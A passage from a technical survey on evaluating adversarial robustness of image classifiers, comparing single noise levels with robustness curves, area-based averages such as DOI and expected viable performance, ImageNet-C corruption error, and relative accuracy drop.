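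A fixed level also suits how designers state their claims. If they claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 alterations of length up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues say an attack must stay below 1.5 to count as breaking it. People may still learn something useful about the model from a larger alteration, but the designers never claimed that the defence could stop it.

This argument holds only when the leaderboard uses the noise level the defence was designed for, and designers have chosen very different levels. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models, most with published defences. Three of the ImageNet defences were designed for ℓ∞ attacks at 16/255, four times RobustBench's level for that dataset, and one of the CIFAR-10 defences was designed for 2/255, a quarter of RobustBench's level for CIFAR-10.

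### The case for the curve

Researchers at the universities of Cagliari and Genoa have made the most sustained case against relying on a single noise level. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the choice of level arbitrary. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, make the same point about evaluating attacks, since an attack can do well at one level and badly at another.

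The choice matters most when two curves cross, since the better model then depends on the noise level. Each entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table gives two points on a model's curve, clean accuracy at ε = 0 and robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The leader has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, while the sixth-placed model, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, has 95.19% and 69.71%, so their curves cross somewhere between the two levels. Among the top ten models, 16 of the 45 pairs swap order in this way, although some of the differences in clean accuracy are very small.

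Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy curves can cross above the standard noise level. They compared two forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the original PGD version and TRADES, which adds a separate penalty for changing the answer when the picture changes slightly. Under full-knowledge attacks, TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 and less accurate at ε = 0.15. They concluded that a comparison at one noise level can't fully show that one defence is better than another, and they strongly advise researchers to report curves.

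This crossing has little practical importance. A noise level of 0.15 is nearly five times RobustBench's standard of 8/255 (about 0.031). Carlini and colleagues say that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, and few people would care which model does better near that level.

The same results show another crossing at a more realistic noise level. Dong and colleagues ran a transfer attack called DIM against the PGD-trained network and an ordinary network with no defence. At 8/255, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 73.3% against 70.0%. They also reported the median size of the smallest alteration that fooled each model, which is the noise level at which accuracy falls to 50%. It was 0.052 for the ordinary network and 0.056 for the PGD-trained one, so the PGD-trained network was more accurate by that point. Someone who tested only at 8/255 might have concluded that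 adversarial training didn't help against this attack.

Curves can also reveal a faulty attack. With no limit on the noise, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every attack should eventually reduce accuracy to 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve to that point. If accuracy levels off at 20% however much noise the attacker may add, the attack is faulty, and an evaluator who tested only at 8/255 could not detect this. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a median smallest alteration above 9 must also be wrong.

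A curve that reaches zero doesn't prove that the attack is good, because a weak attack may also reach zero, but at a higher noise level than a strong one. The evaluator still has to compare the attack with others. Cinà and colleagues describe a scoring system that does this across noise levels, where 100% means matching the best results known from all the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, one software library's version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while another's scored 26%. An evaluator who used the second library would have made every model look more robust than it was.

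### Two ways to draw a curve

The obvious way to draw the whole curve is to run an attack such as PGD at several noise levels and join up the results. Ten levels take about ten times as much computation as one. Carlini and colleagues suggest a quicker method, which Dong and colleagues used. It runs a binary search on each picture for the smallest noise level at which the attack succeeds.

Suppose an attack fools the model on some picture at 16/255. The evaluator tries 8/255 and the attack works again. At 4/255 it fails, at 6/255 it works, and at 5/255 it fails. After these four extra runs, the evaluator knows that the smallest alteration this attack can find is between 5/255 and 6/255. Trying every whole step from 1 to 15 would have taken 15 runs. The method assumes that an attack that works at one level also works at every higher level. This is true of a perfect attack, but a real one might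 succeed at 6/255 and fail at 8/255. The evaluator should therefore count any success as a success at all higher levels too.

Each run in the search also needs enough steps. According to Dong's 2020 supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, the full-knowledge attacks took 20 steps at each noise level, which is few by the standards of Carlini and colleagues. Some of the curves may therefore be too high, especially at large noise levels, where the attack has to move the input further.

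The other method uses a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest alteration that fools the model instead of working within a fixed limit. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are early examples. Scionis and colleagues built a newer one by modifying Auto-PGD:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how far the picture is from the nearest wrong answer, and take that distance as the first limit.
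2. Take a gradient step within the limit.
3. If the altered picture fools the model, record it if it is the smallest success so far, and tighten the limit. If it doesn't, loosen the limit.
4. Repeat, with smaller and smaller adjustments to the limit.

At the end, every picture has a distance dᵢ, the size of the smallest alteration found, with dᵢ = 0 if the model was wrong from the start. The whole curve then follows from counting:

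$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[d_i>\varepsilon\big]$$

Suppose ten pictures have distances of 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 90%, because only one distance is zero. Seven distances are above 4, so accuracy at 4/255 is 70%. At 8/255 it is 50%, at 16/255 it is 10%, and at 20/255 it is zero. The evaluator can read off the accuracy at any other noise level from the same distances, without running more attacks.

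Like any measured accuracy, the curve is an upper bound, and adding attacks or running them for longer can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues used this to save time when comparing two CIFAR-10 models, one of which had already been through the full test. They gave the other a short test, and its curve was lower at every noise level. A longer test could only have widened the gap, so they didn't need to run it.

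### What the curve costs

Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's computation in queries, counting each forward pass through the model (to get its output) and each backward pass (to get a gradient). At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack used about 190 queries per picture on models with no robust accuracy and about 6,700 on models with 67.8%. Robust models probably take longer to test because AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and stops on a picture once one succeeds.

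Their largest set of minimum-norm attacks uses 12,000 queries per picture, so computing the whole curve for a highly robust model takes less than twice as many queries as running AutoAttack at one noise level. Their smallest set uses 4,000 queries, which is fewer than AutoAttack needs for that one level.

The curves that take less computation are still useful because their attacks are not much weaker than AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues chose the attacks using 17 models and tested them on another 13. The 12,000-query set was very slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ levels, where it gave robust accuracies 0.2 points higher on average, and stronger at the standard ℓ2 levels, where its accuracies were 1.5 points lower.

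The extra computation is thus a weak reason to test only one level, at least for models with ordinary gradients. All the attacks in these sets rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets can't properly test a defence that masks its gradients. AutoAttack tests such a defence better because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. To get a curve for such a defence, an evaluator still has to add other attacks to the sets or repeat AutoAttack at several levels.

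### How much do rankings change?

*Adversarial Frontiers* is also the most direct test of whether the choice of noise level affects which defence looks best. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 (C1 to C20) and 10 for ImageNet (I1 to I10). They ran AutoAttack at ten noise levels, using 1,000 pictures for each combination of model and norm, and ranked the models at each level.

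Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models had best and worst ranks at least five places apart. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models had best and worst ranks at least two places apart.

However, changes in rank can exaggerate small differences in accuracy. Under ℓ2 at the standard level of 0.5, the models ranked 9th to 13th on CIFAR-10 scored between 64.2% and 65.8%, a difference of 16 pictures out of 1,000. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top two models were one picture apart.

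Scionis and colleagues also looked for pairs of models that swap order above the standard noise level, and they report only one under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, I3 led I1 by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255, but I1 was ahead at larger noise levels. At least five pairs must have swapped, because four other models scored between I3 and I1 at 4/255, and I1 can't overtake I3 unless each of those four also swaps places with I1 or I3. They probably counted only clear crossings, or only the pairs they chose to examine.

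Even so, if clear crossings above the standard level are this rare under ℓ∞, most of the changes in rank on ImageNet must come from smaller noise levels or from models with nearly equal scores. RobustBench's clean accuracies would lead us to expect crossings at smaller levels. An operator who expects only very faint alterations should therefore look at clean accuracy as well as the leaderboard's ranking.

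Scionis and colleagues also rank the models by an index that summarises each whole curve. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the setting of RobustBench's largest table, no model moves by more than two places between this ranking and the one at the standard level. On ImageNet, I3 falls from first to fourth, and the others move by at most one place. For ℓ∞, then, a single well-chosen level gives nearly the same ranking as the whole curve.

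The two rankings differ much more under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. C8 goes from 14th to 3rd and C9 from 16th to 7th. At the standard level, C9 had 58.9% accuracy and C19 had 71.1%, but C9 was ahead at larger levels. This is partly because C19 was trained for ℓ∞ attacks, while C9 was trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had any ℓ2 training, so at least 12 of the 17 that moved by five places or more had none. The ℓ2 result is good evidence that one noise level isn't enough to compare models with different training, but weaker evidence that it isn't enough when all the models were trained for the norm being tested.

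### Changing the norm

A complete curve still covers only one norm, and changing the norm can affect the results more than changing the noise level. Scionis and colleagues tested four norms, including two not yet discussed here, ℓ0 and ℓ1. The ℓ0 norm counts how many places in the picture have changed, regardless of the size of each change, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 level of 12 lets the attacker change 12 values from their minimum to their maximum, or shift almost all 3,072 values by a single step of 1/255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the first option but easily allows the second.

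These are the accuracies of six CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack:

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ1 at 12 | ℓ2 at 0.5 | ℓ∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C10 and C11 are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper and differ mainly in the norm used for training. C10 leads by 13.5 points under ℓ∞, but C11 leads by 11.4 under ℓ2 and 37.8 under ℓ1. C16 looks useless in this table, but it ranks first of the 20 under ℓ0, where C6 ranks only 13th on the index. C9 was trained on several norms at once and is among the top three under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but it still ranks 15th under ℓ∞.

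Dong and colleagues found that models trained for ℓ∞ also do well under ℓ2, and these results agree. Of the 12 models trained only for ℓ∞, 11 had 58% to 71% accuracy under ℓ2 at a noise level of 0.5, and the other had 0% under all three norms in the table. But the same 11 models had only 5% to 17% accuracy under ℓ1. Robustness to faint changes across the whole picture seems to carry over to ℓ2 at this fairly low noise level, but hardly at all to attacks that can make a few large changes.

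The norm used in training explains only part of the difference. All ten ImageNet models had ℓ∞ training, but the gap between I4 and I1 grew from 6 points under ℓ∞ at 4/255 (51.3% and 45.2%) to 28 points under ℓ2 at 3.0 (34.3% and 6.5%). I4 and two other models from the same paper were near the top under all four norms, so some models are broadly more robust despite training against only one kind of attack.

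A poor result in one norm doesn't refute a defence's claim about another. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to norms as to noise levels, and they consider it meaningless to compare a defence built for ℓ∞ with one built for ℓ0. An operator choosing between the two still has to decide which attacks are more likely. RobustBench's tables cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so they don't help with attacks that change only a few pixels. Testing more noise levels in those two norms also wouldn't have revealed C6's 9.1% under ℓ1.

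## What an average over noise levels measures

A robustness curve has a value at every noise level, but ranking models requires one number for each. Evaluators usually average the curve so that they don't have to pick a single level. The average also has an exact meaning in terms of how much an attacker has to alter each picture. But it depends on which levels are included, and two models with the same average can suit very different purposes.

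### From a list of levels to an area

Write ρ(ε) for robust accuracy at noise level ε. Suppose an evaluator measures it at K + 1 levels, from ε₀ = 0 up to a maximum ε_K = M. The simplest summary is the plain mean:

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\rho(\varepsilon_k)$$

The alternative is the area under the curve from 0 to M. The trapezoid rule estimates it by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the strips underneath:

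$$\int_0^M \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\rho(\varepsilon_{k-1})+\rho(\varepsilon_k)}{2}\,(\varepsilon_k-\varepsilon_{k-1})$$

Dividing the area by M gives an average accuracy. When the levels are equally spaced, this trapezoid average differs from the plain mean only in giving the first and last levels half as much weight as the others. With five levels, clean accuracy has a weight of 20% in the plain mean and 12.5% in the trapezoid average.

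### The area is an average distance

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of pictures whose distance dᵢ, the size of the smallest successful alteration, is greater than ε, so

$$\int_0^M \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^M \mathbb{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_i,M)$$

The middle step calculates each picture's contribution separately. A picture counts as correct at every noise level below its distance dᵢ and at none above it, so it adds dᵢ to the total, or M if the model classifies it correctly over the whole range. The area is therefore the mean distance to a mistake, counting distances above M as M and pictures the model already misclassifies as zero.

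The ten pictures used earlier to draw a curve had distances of 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. With M = 8/255, the last five count as 8 each, so the total is 57 and the area, which is the mean, is 5.7/255. Dividing by 8/255 gives an average accuracy of 71%. The trapezoid rule, using accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, gives an area of 5.6/255. If M is 20/255 or more, no distance is cut off and the area is the ordinary mean, 8.4/255.

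Mean distance is one of the oldest measures of robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness as the average size of the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. This definition includes wrong answers, so a wrong answer that is hard to change raises the average. If the misclassified picture among the ten needed an alteration of 10/255 to change its label, the mean would rise from 8.4 to 9.4. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots a separate "margin curve" for this version, which shows how often the model's answer changes, whether or not it was right. By this measure, a model that gave every picture the same label would look perfectly robust.

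### Two models with the same average

Consider two invented models:

| Noise level | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The trapezoid average is also 50% for both, so each has a mean distance of 4/255 with distances capped at 8/255. The median distance is also 4/255 for both. But A is more accurate by 20 percentage points at 2/255, and B is more accurate by 25 points at 8/255.

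Most of A's pictures have middling distances. A is wrong on only 5% of pictures before any attack and withstands noise of 8/255 on only 5%. B is wrong on 30% before any attack, but withstands 8/255 on another 30%. A and B have the same average because it is calculated by adding up distances. One picture that goes from wrong to withstanding 8/255 raises the average as much as eight pictures that each gain 1/255.

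For the same two models, the plain means are 75% for A and 60% for B if the evaluator stops at 4/255. If the evaluator keeps the full range but leaves out clean accuracy, the means are 38.75% for A and 45% for B, so B ranks higher.

### Spacing and range as weights

Any such average has the form

$$\int \rho(\varepsilon)\,w(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where the weights w add up to 1. For the area up to M, the weight is the same everywhere below M and zero above it. For a plain mean over a list, the weight sits on the listed levels, so a part of the range with many levels counts for more.

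Suppose the evaluator tests noise levels of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If the curves are straight between the points in the table, A has 87.5% accuracy at 1/255 and B has 65%. The plain means are now 63.5% for A and 55% for B, because three of the five levels are at or below 2/255. The trapezoid rule mostly corrects for the uneven spacing and gives 51.9% for A and 50% for B. The remaining difference comes from drawing a straight line between 4/255 and 8/255, where A's curve falls below that line.

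A set of weights can be justified by how likely each noise level is. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) takes this view and suggests equal weights when nothing is known about the application. But ε is the attacker's limit, and an attacker who can use 8/255 has no reason to stop at 2/255 if the smaller alteration fails. Spreading the weight over many levels therefore makes sense if the evaluator doesn't know the limit or if different attackers have different limits, but not as a description of one attacker who picks a size at random.

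If the attacker's limit is known, only two points on the curve matter, clean accuracy and accuracy at that limit, so the 50% average isn't needed to choose between A and B. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and, as in the PubDef calculation, let q be the share of pictures that come from attackers. A's overall accuracy is 95(1 − q) + 5q and B's is 70(1 − q) + 30q, so A is better unless more than half of the pictures are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked picture is ten times as bad as one on an ordinary picture, B becomes the better choice once q passes about 9%.

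The upper limit needs its own justification. It could be the point at which somebody would notice the alteration. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read paper ballots, reports that alterations to its images were imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable at 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255. A limit of 16/255 would be reasonable there if officials look at the images, but not if the system runs unattended. The limit could also be the point at which people can no longer tell what the picture shows, since a model cannot reasonably be expected to classify images beyond it.

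### What happens without an upper limit

Research on randomised smoothing shows what can go wrong when the distances have no upper limit. This defence classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies would get that answer, a proof guarantees that no alteration with ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The guaranteed distance is 1.28σ when p is 90% and 3.09σ when p is 99.9%.

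Papers on the method often report the average certified radius, which is the mean of these guaranteed distances with wrong answers counted as zero. By the identity above, it is the area under the curve of guaranteed accuracy. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it. They proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average, however high, if the evaluator samples enough noisy copies of each input. With more copies, its guaranteed distance grows without limit on the one class it gets right, which outweighs the zeros for every other class.

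In their example, half of the pictures belong to each of two classes and σ is 1. One classifier always gives the same answer. The other is right on every picture, with 90% of the noisy copies agreeing. The constant classifier leads by 0.565 to 0.544 with 50 copies, trails by 0.750 to 0.756 with 100, and leads again by 0.913 to 0.909 with 200 and by some margin with any larger number. Cutting off distances at 1 would correct the ranking in this example, because with enough copies the constant classifier would score 0.5 and the other 1.0.

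Sun and colleagues found the same bias in real training methods. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much guaranteed distance as raising it from 0 to 76%, so a method can improve its average by concentrating on easy pictures. They built one that does so deliberately, partly by discarding hard pictures during training, and it had the highest average on CIFAR-10. These are the figures for σ = 0.5:

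| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Concentrating on easy pictures | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The identity holds closely here. Applying the trapezoid rule to all their accuracies, at intervals of 0.25, gives areas of 0.564 and 0.759. As with models A and B, which method has the higher average depends on the upper limit. Up to 0.5, plain noise training averages 57.4% accuracy and the other method 54.6%.

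The second method's high average reflects a large advantage at large distances, but researchers have treated the average as proof of all-round progress. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers that customised their models and claimed the best results. Seven relied on the average without improving accuracy at every distance. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best accuracy at each distance when the number of noisy copies is fixed, and the whole distribution of p when that number varies.

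### When accuracy rises with the noise level

True robust accuracy never rises with ε, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one. If measured accuracy rises, the attack, which starts afresh at each level, missed adversarial examples at the higher level that it had found at a lower one.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* contains an extreme case. Under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network rose from 0% at a noise budget of 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the image entirely. The altered images didn't get noisier as the budget grew, which is a sign of gradient masking. No model's accuracy rose when the attack used the difference of logits ratio as its loss.

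A similar warning sign appeared in the published results for the AI-Guardian defence. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) points out that in all of the defence's plots of attack success, some attacks did worse with a larger budget. On MNIST, Auto-PGD succeeded 20% of the time at an ℓ∞ level of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. An attack built for AI-Guardian then cut the defence's accuracy to 0% at a level of 0.25.

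Training can also cause accuracy to rise. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that networks trained and tested on FGSM examples could be more accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its single step, and the network can learn to recognise the label from the resulting pattern, an effect called label leaking. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes it as higher accuracy at larger alterations than at smaller ones, which makes sense if a stronger pattern is easier to recognise. The 2016 paper advises against testing with FGSM or other attacks that use the correct label. This advice is sound for single-step attacks but too broad for modern ones, since PGD also uses the label.

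A failed attack at one level also distorts the average. Suppose the attack on model A had failed at 8/255, leaving 35% accuracy instead of 5%. A's plain mean would be 56%, and A would appear to beat B. If the evaluator also counted inputs the attack had already fooled at smaller noise levels as fooled at 8/255, accuracy there would be at most 20%, and the mean would fall to 53%. That is still too high, so the attack needs to be fixed before its results are averaged.

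### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues use the area to rank defences without choosing a reference noise level. For each picture, they take the largest distance that any model in their pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as good as the best real one on every picture, and they call its curve the "defense frontier". The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is a model's area divided by the frontier's. The range extends to the level where the frontier reaches zero, so no distance is cut off and the index reduces to a ratio of sums:

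$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_i(g)}$$

where g runs over all the models in the pool. Suppose the pool has two models and the test set has three pictures. Model P has distances of 2, 6 and 10, and model Q has 5, 4 and 3. The frontier is 5, 6 and 10, so P scores 18/21 = 86% and Q scores 12/21 = 57%.

Now add model R, with distances of 0, 0 and 30. The frontier becomes 5, 6 and 30, and the scores drop to 44% for P and 29% for Q. P and Q keep their order because they share the same denominator. R scores highest, at 73%, although it gets two of the three unaltered pictures wrong. An average without an upper limit has this weakness, and dividing by the frontier doesn't fix it, because within a pool the DOI ranks models exactly as their mean distances would.

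The scores are therefore hard to interpret outside the pool. Under ℓ∞, the best ImageNet model scored 83.9% and the second-best CIFAR-10 model 83.8%, but each figure is relative to a different frontier, so the similar scores don't mean the two models are equally robust. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index is relative and have published a fixed pool so that everyone can measure new defences against the same frontier. They also warn that an area doesn't show whether a model is robust at small or large noise levels.

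A stronger attack can raise a model's score. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ0, model C9's score rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the attacks were allowed three times as many queries. C9's own distances can only have shrunk, so the frontier must have shrunk more. A measured DOI, unlike a measured area, is therefore not an upper bound on the true value. If a model in the pool masked its gradients, its inflated distances would also raise the frontier and lower every other model's score.

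### Expected viable performance

McCoppin and colleagues object to averages that reward accuracy too low to be of use. A post office might save money with a machine that misreads up to 5% of addresses and lose money with anything worse. It wouldn't then matter whether a failing machine misread 40% or 60%. Their expected viable performance (EVP) counts accuracy only while it stays at or above a threshold τ:

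$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where D_τ is the noise level at which accuracy first falls below τ. These are the results for models A and B, in units of 1/255, if the curves are straight between the measured points:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.05 | 2.40 |
| 25% | 3.68 | at least 4.00 |

EVP separates the two models, but which one scores higher depends on the threshold. McCoppin and colleagues saw the same reversal in four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network was best for thresholds above about 95%, and one trained against ℓ2 alterations of 0.25 was best between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, networks trained against larger alterations were best. They regard this as an advantage, because the threshold should be based on the costs of the application. If an evaluator can state those costs,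 EVP gives a more relevant answer than the plain area.

Their default thresholds are harder to defend. They add half a standard deviation to chance level:

$$\tau=\frac1C+0.5\sqrt{\frac1C\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)}$$

where C is the number of classes. This gives 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000. A model with 1.7% accuracy is better than guessing, but hardly anyone would call it viable.

The sharp cut-off causes problems too. B scores zero at a threshold of 70%, because its accuracy falls below that as soon as any noise is allowed, but it would score 1.30 at 60%. McCoppin and colleagues mention a softer threshold as future work. The cut-off also makes their trapezoid estimate less accurate. The estimate sets accuracy to zero at the first tested noise level where it is below the threshold, and draws a sloping line down to that point. This gives A a score of 3.55 at a threshold of 50%, when the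 exact figure is 3.05. Testing noise levels closer together reduces the error, and they recommend steps of at most 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm.

They also describe an older tool, ROBY, which ignores how far accuracy exceeds the threshold and reports only the share of the plausible range in which the model remains viable. With a threshold of 50% and a range of 8/255, A and B would tie again, at 4/8 each.

### ImageNet-C and ordinary corruption

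The best-known average over levels of damage has no attacker at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as random noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation pictures at five severities each. They add up a model's error rates E over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early network:

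$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7%, so its error rates were on average about three-quarters of AlexNet's.

Robust accuracy measures performance on the worst permitted alteration of each picture, whereas ImageNet-C measures average performance on corruptions not designed to fool the model. A good mCE is therefore no evidence of a good robustness curve. Accuracy on ImageNet-C may also legitimately rise with severity, because a severe corruption doesn't include the milder ones as options. For example, brightening a dark photograph can make it easier to recognise.

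The choice of baseline can change which model has the lower average relative error over several corruptions, because it sets the weight of each corruption. For a single corruption, the baseline only rescales the scores, so Hendrycks and Dietterich are right in that case that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet. Suppose one model has error rates of 20% and 60% on two corruptions and another has 40% and 45%. With a baseline error rate of 100% on both, the first model has the lower average, at 40% against 42.5%. With baseline error rates of 90% and 60%, the second model has the lower average, at 59.7% against 61.1%.

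ImageNet-C's five severities are also a choice. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much visual information each corrupted picture had lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the nine corruptions checked, ImageNet-C covered only 33% to 59% of that scale, and almost none of its pictures with Gaussian noise scored below 0.5. One network did better than a related one on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures but worse across the whole scale.

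Their alternative is the area under the accuracy curve, with equal weight on every degree of visual loss. They allow other weights for particular applications, such as extra weight on heavy snow for a system used in the Arctic. Equal steps of visual loss are easier to justify than five preset values, but they still depend on one formula for visual quality, which works only for changes to pixel values, not for rotations or other geometric changes.

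Researchers disagree about how severe the corruption should get. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses ImageNet-C's corruptions, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Shen and colleagues include corruption up to complete visual loss, but they also tested 7,718 people on the corrupted pictures and compared each network's curve with the human one, so a network isn't penalised for failing where people also fail. With Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people once visual loss exceeded 0.85, but none matched human accuracy over the whole scale.

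The area under the curve also depends on clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues consider it unfair to compare areas between models with different clean accuracy, and *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides each curve by clean accuracy before taking the area.

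## Why researchers report relative change in accuracy

Models differ widely in clean accuracy, which is their accuracy before any attack. Going by the gaps that Bunzel reports, it ranges from 44.7% to 95.2% for the defended models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table and from 52.9% to 81.5% for the ImageNet models. Images that a model misclassifies without an attack also count as errors under attack, so robust accuracy reflects both general accuracy and resistance to attack. Researchers who want to measure resistance alone usually divide by clean accuracy.

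Relative change takes a model's starting accuracy into account, while a count of percentage points lost does not. On average, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models fall from 87.5% to 53.4% at a noise level of 8/255, and its CIFAR-100 models fall from 66.6% to 32.1%. Both groups lose about 34 points, but that is 39% of the starting accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52% on CIFAR-100. A model with 30% clean accuracy can't lose more than 30 points, so counting points lost can make a poor model look robust.

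Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy sometimes changes which model ranks higher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for 17 RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using AutoAttack at 4/255. A small XCiT network fell from 74.5% to 43.1%, and a WideResNet-50-2 fell from 69.6% to 42.4%. The XCiT network was slightly more accurate under attack, but it kept 57.9% of its clean accuracy, while the WideResNet kept 60.9%. Someone who wants to measure resistance alone would call the WideResNet more robust, because the XCiT network's lead was much larger before the attack.

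### Three versions of one ratio

As before, ρ(0) is clean accuracy and ρ(ε) is accuracy under attack at noise level ε. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of clean accuracy that a model loses. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the share that it keeps. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) defines a relative change, C, which is the negative of the share lost. The last column of the table shows the results for a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 40%.

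| Measure | Formula | No damage | Every picture wrong | From 90% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative adversarial accuracy drop | (ρ(0) − ρ(ε)) / ρ(0) | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Normalised accuracy | ρ(ε) / ρ(0) | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Relative change, C | (ρ(ε) − ρ(0)) / ρ(0) | 0 | −1 | −0.56 |

All three measures divide by the clean accuracy of the same model, so they contain the same information. Readers still have to check whether a higher score is better, as with normalised accuracy, or worse, as with the relative drop.

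The relative drop also has a concrete meaning. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count an attack's success rate only on pictures that the model classified correctly to begin with, and point out that

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\rho(0)\,(1-\text{success rate})$$

An attack's success rate equals the relative drop in accuracy if every picture the model got wrong at the start also counts as wrong under attack. For a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, both figures are 56%. If the evaluator alters all the pictures and a few wrong answers become right, the relative drop is slightly smaller than the success rate.

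Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the success rate to compare networks trained on the same pictures at different resolutions. They measured how large an alteration the attack needed to reach a 90% success rate. This target takes account of each network's clean accuracy, so a network doesn't seem easier to attack just because it makes more ordinary mistakes. One test used photographs of vegetable seeds and an undefended classifier built on CLIP (a network trained on pictures and their captions). The attack needed a mean squared change of 1.74 millionths at 64 × 64 pixels, but only a tenth of that at 400 × 400.

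### The ratio over a whole curve

Kunhardt and colleagues also wanted a single score for a range of noise levels. Their R divides the area under the robustness curve by the clean accuracy and by the width of the interval. For an interval from 0 to M,

$$R=\frac{1}{\rho(0)\,M}\int_0^M\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

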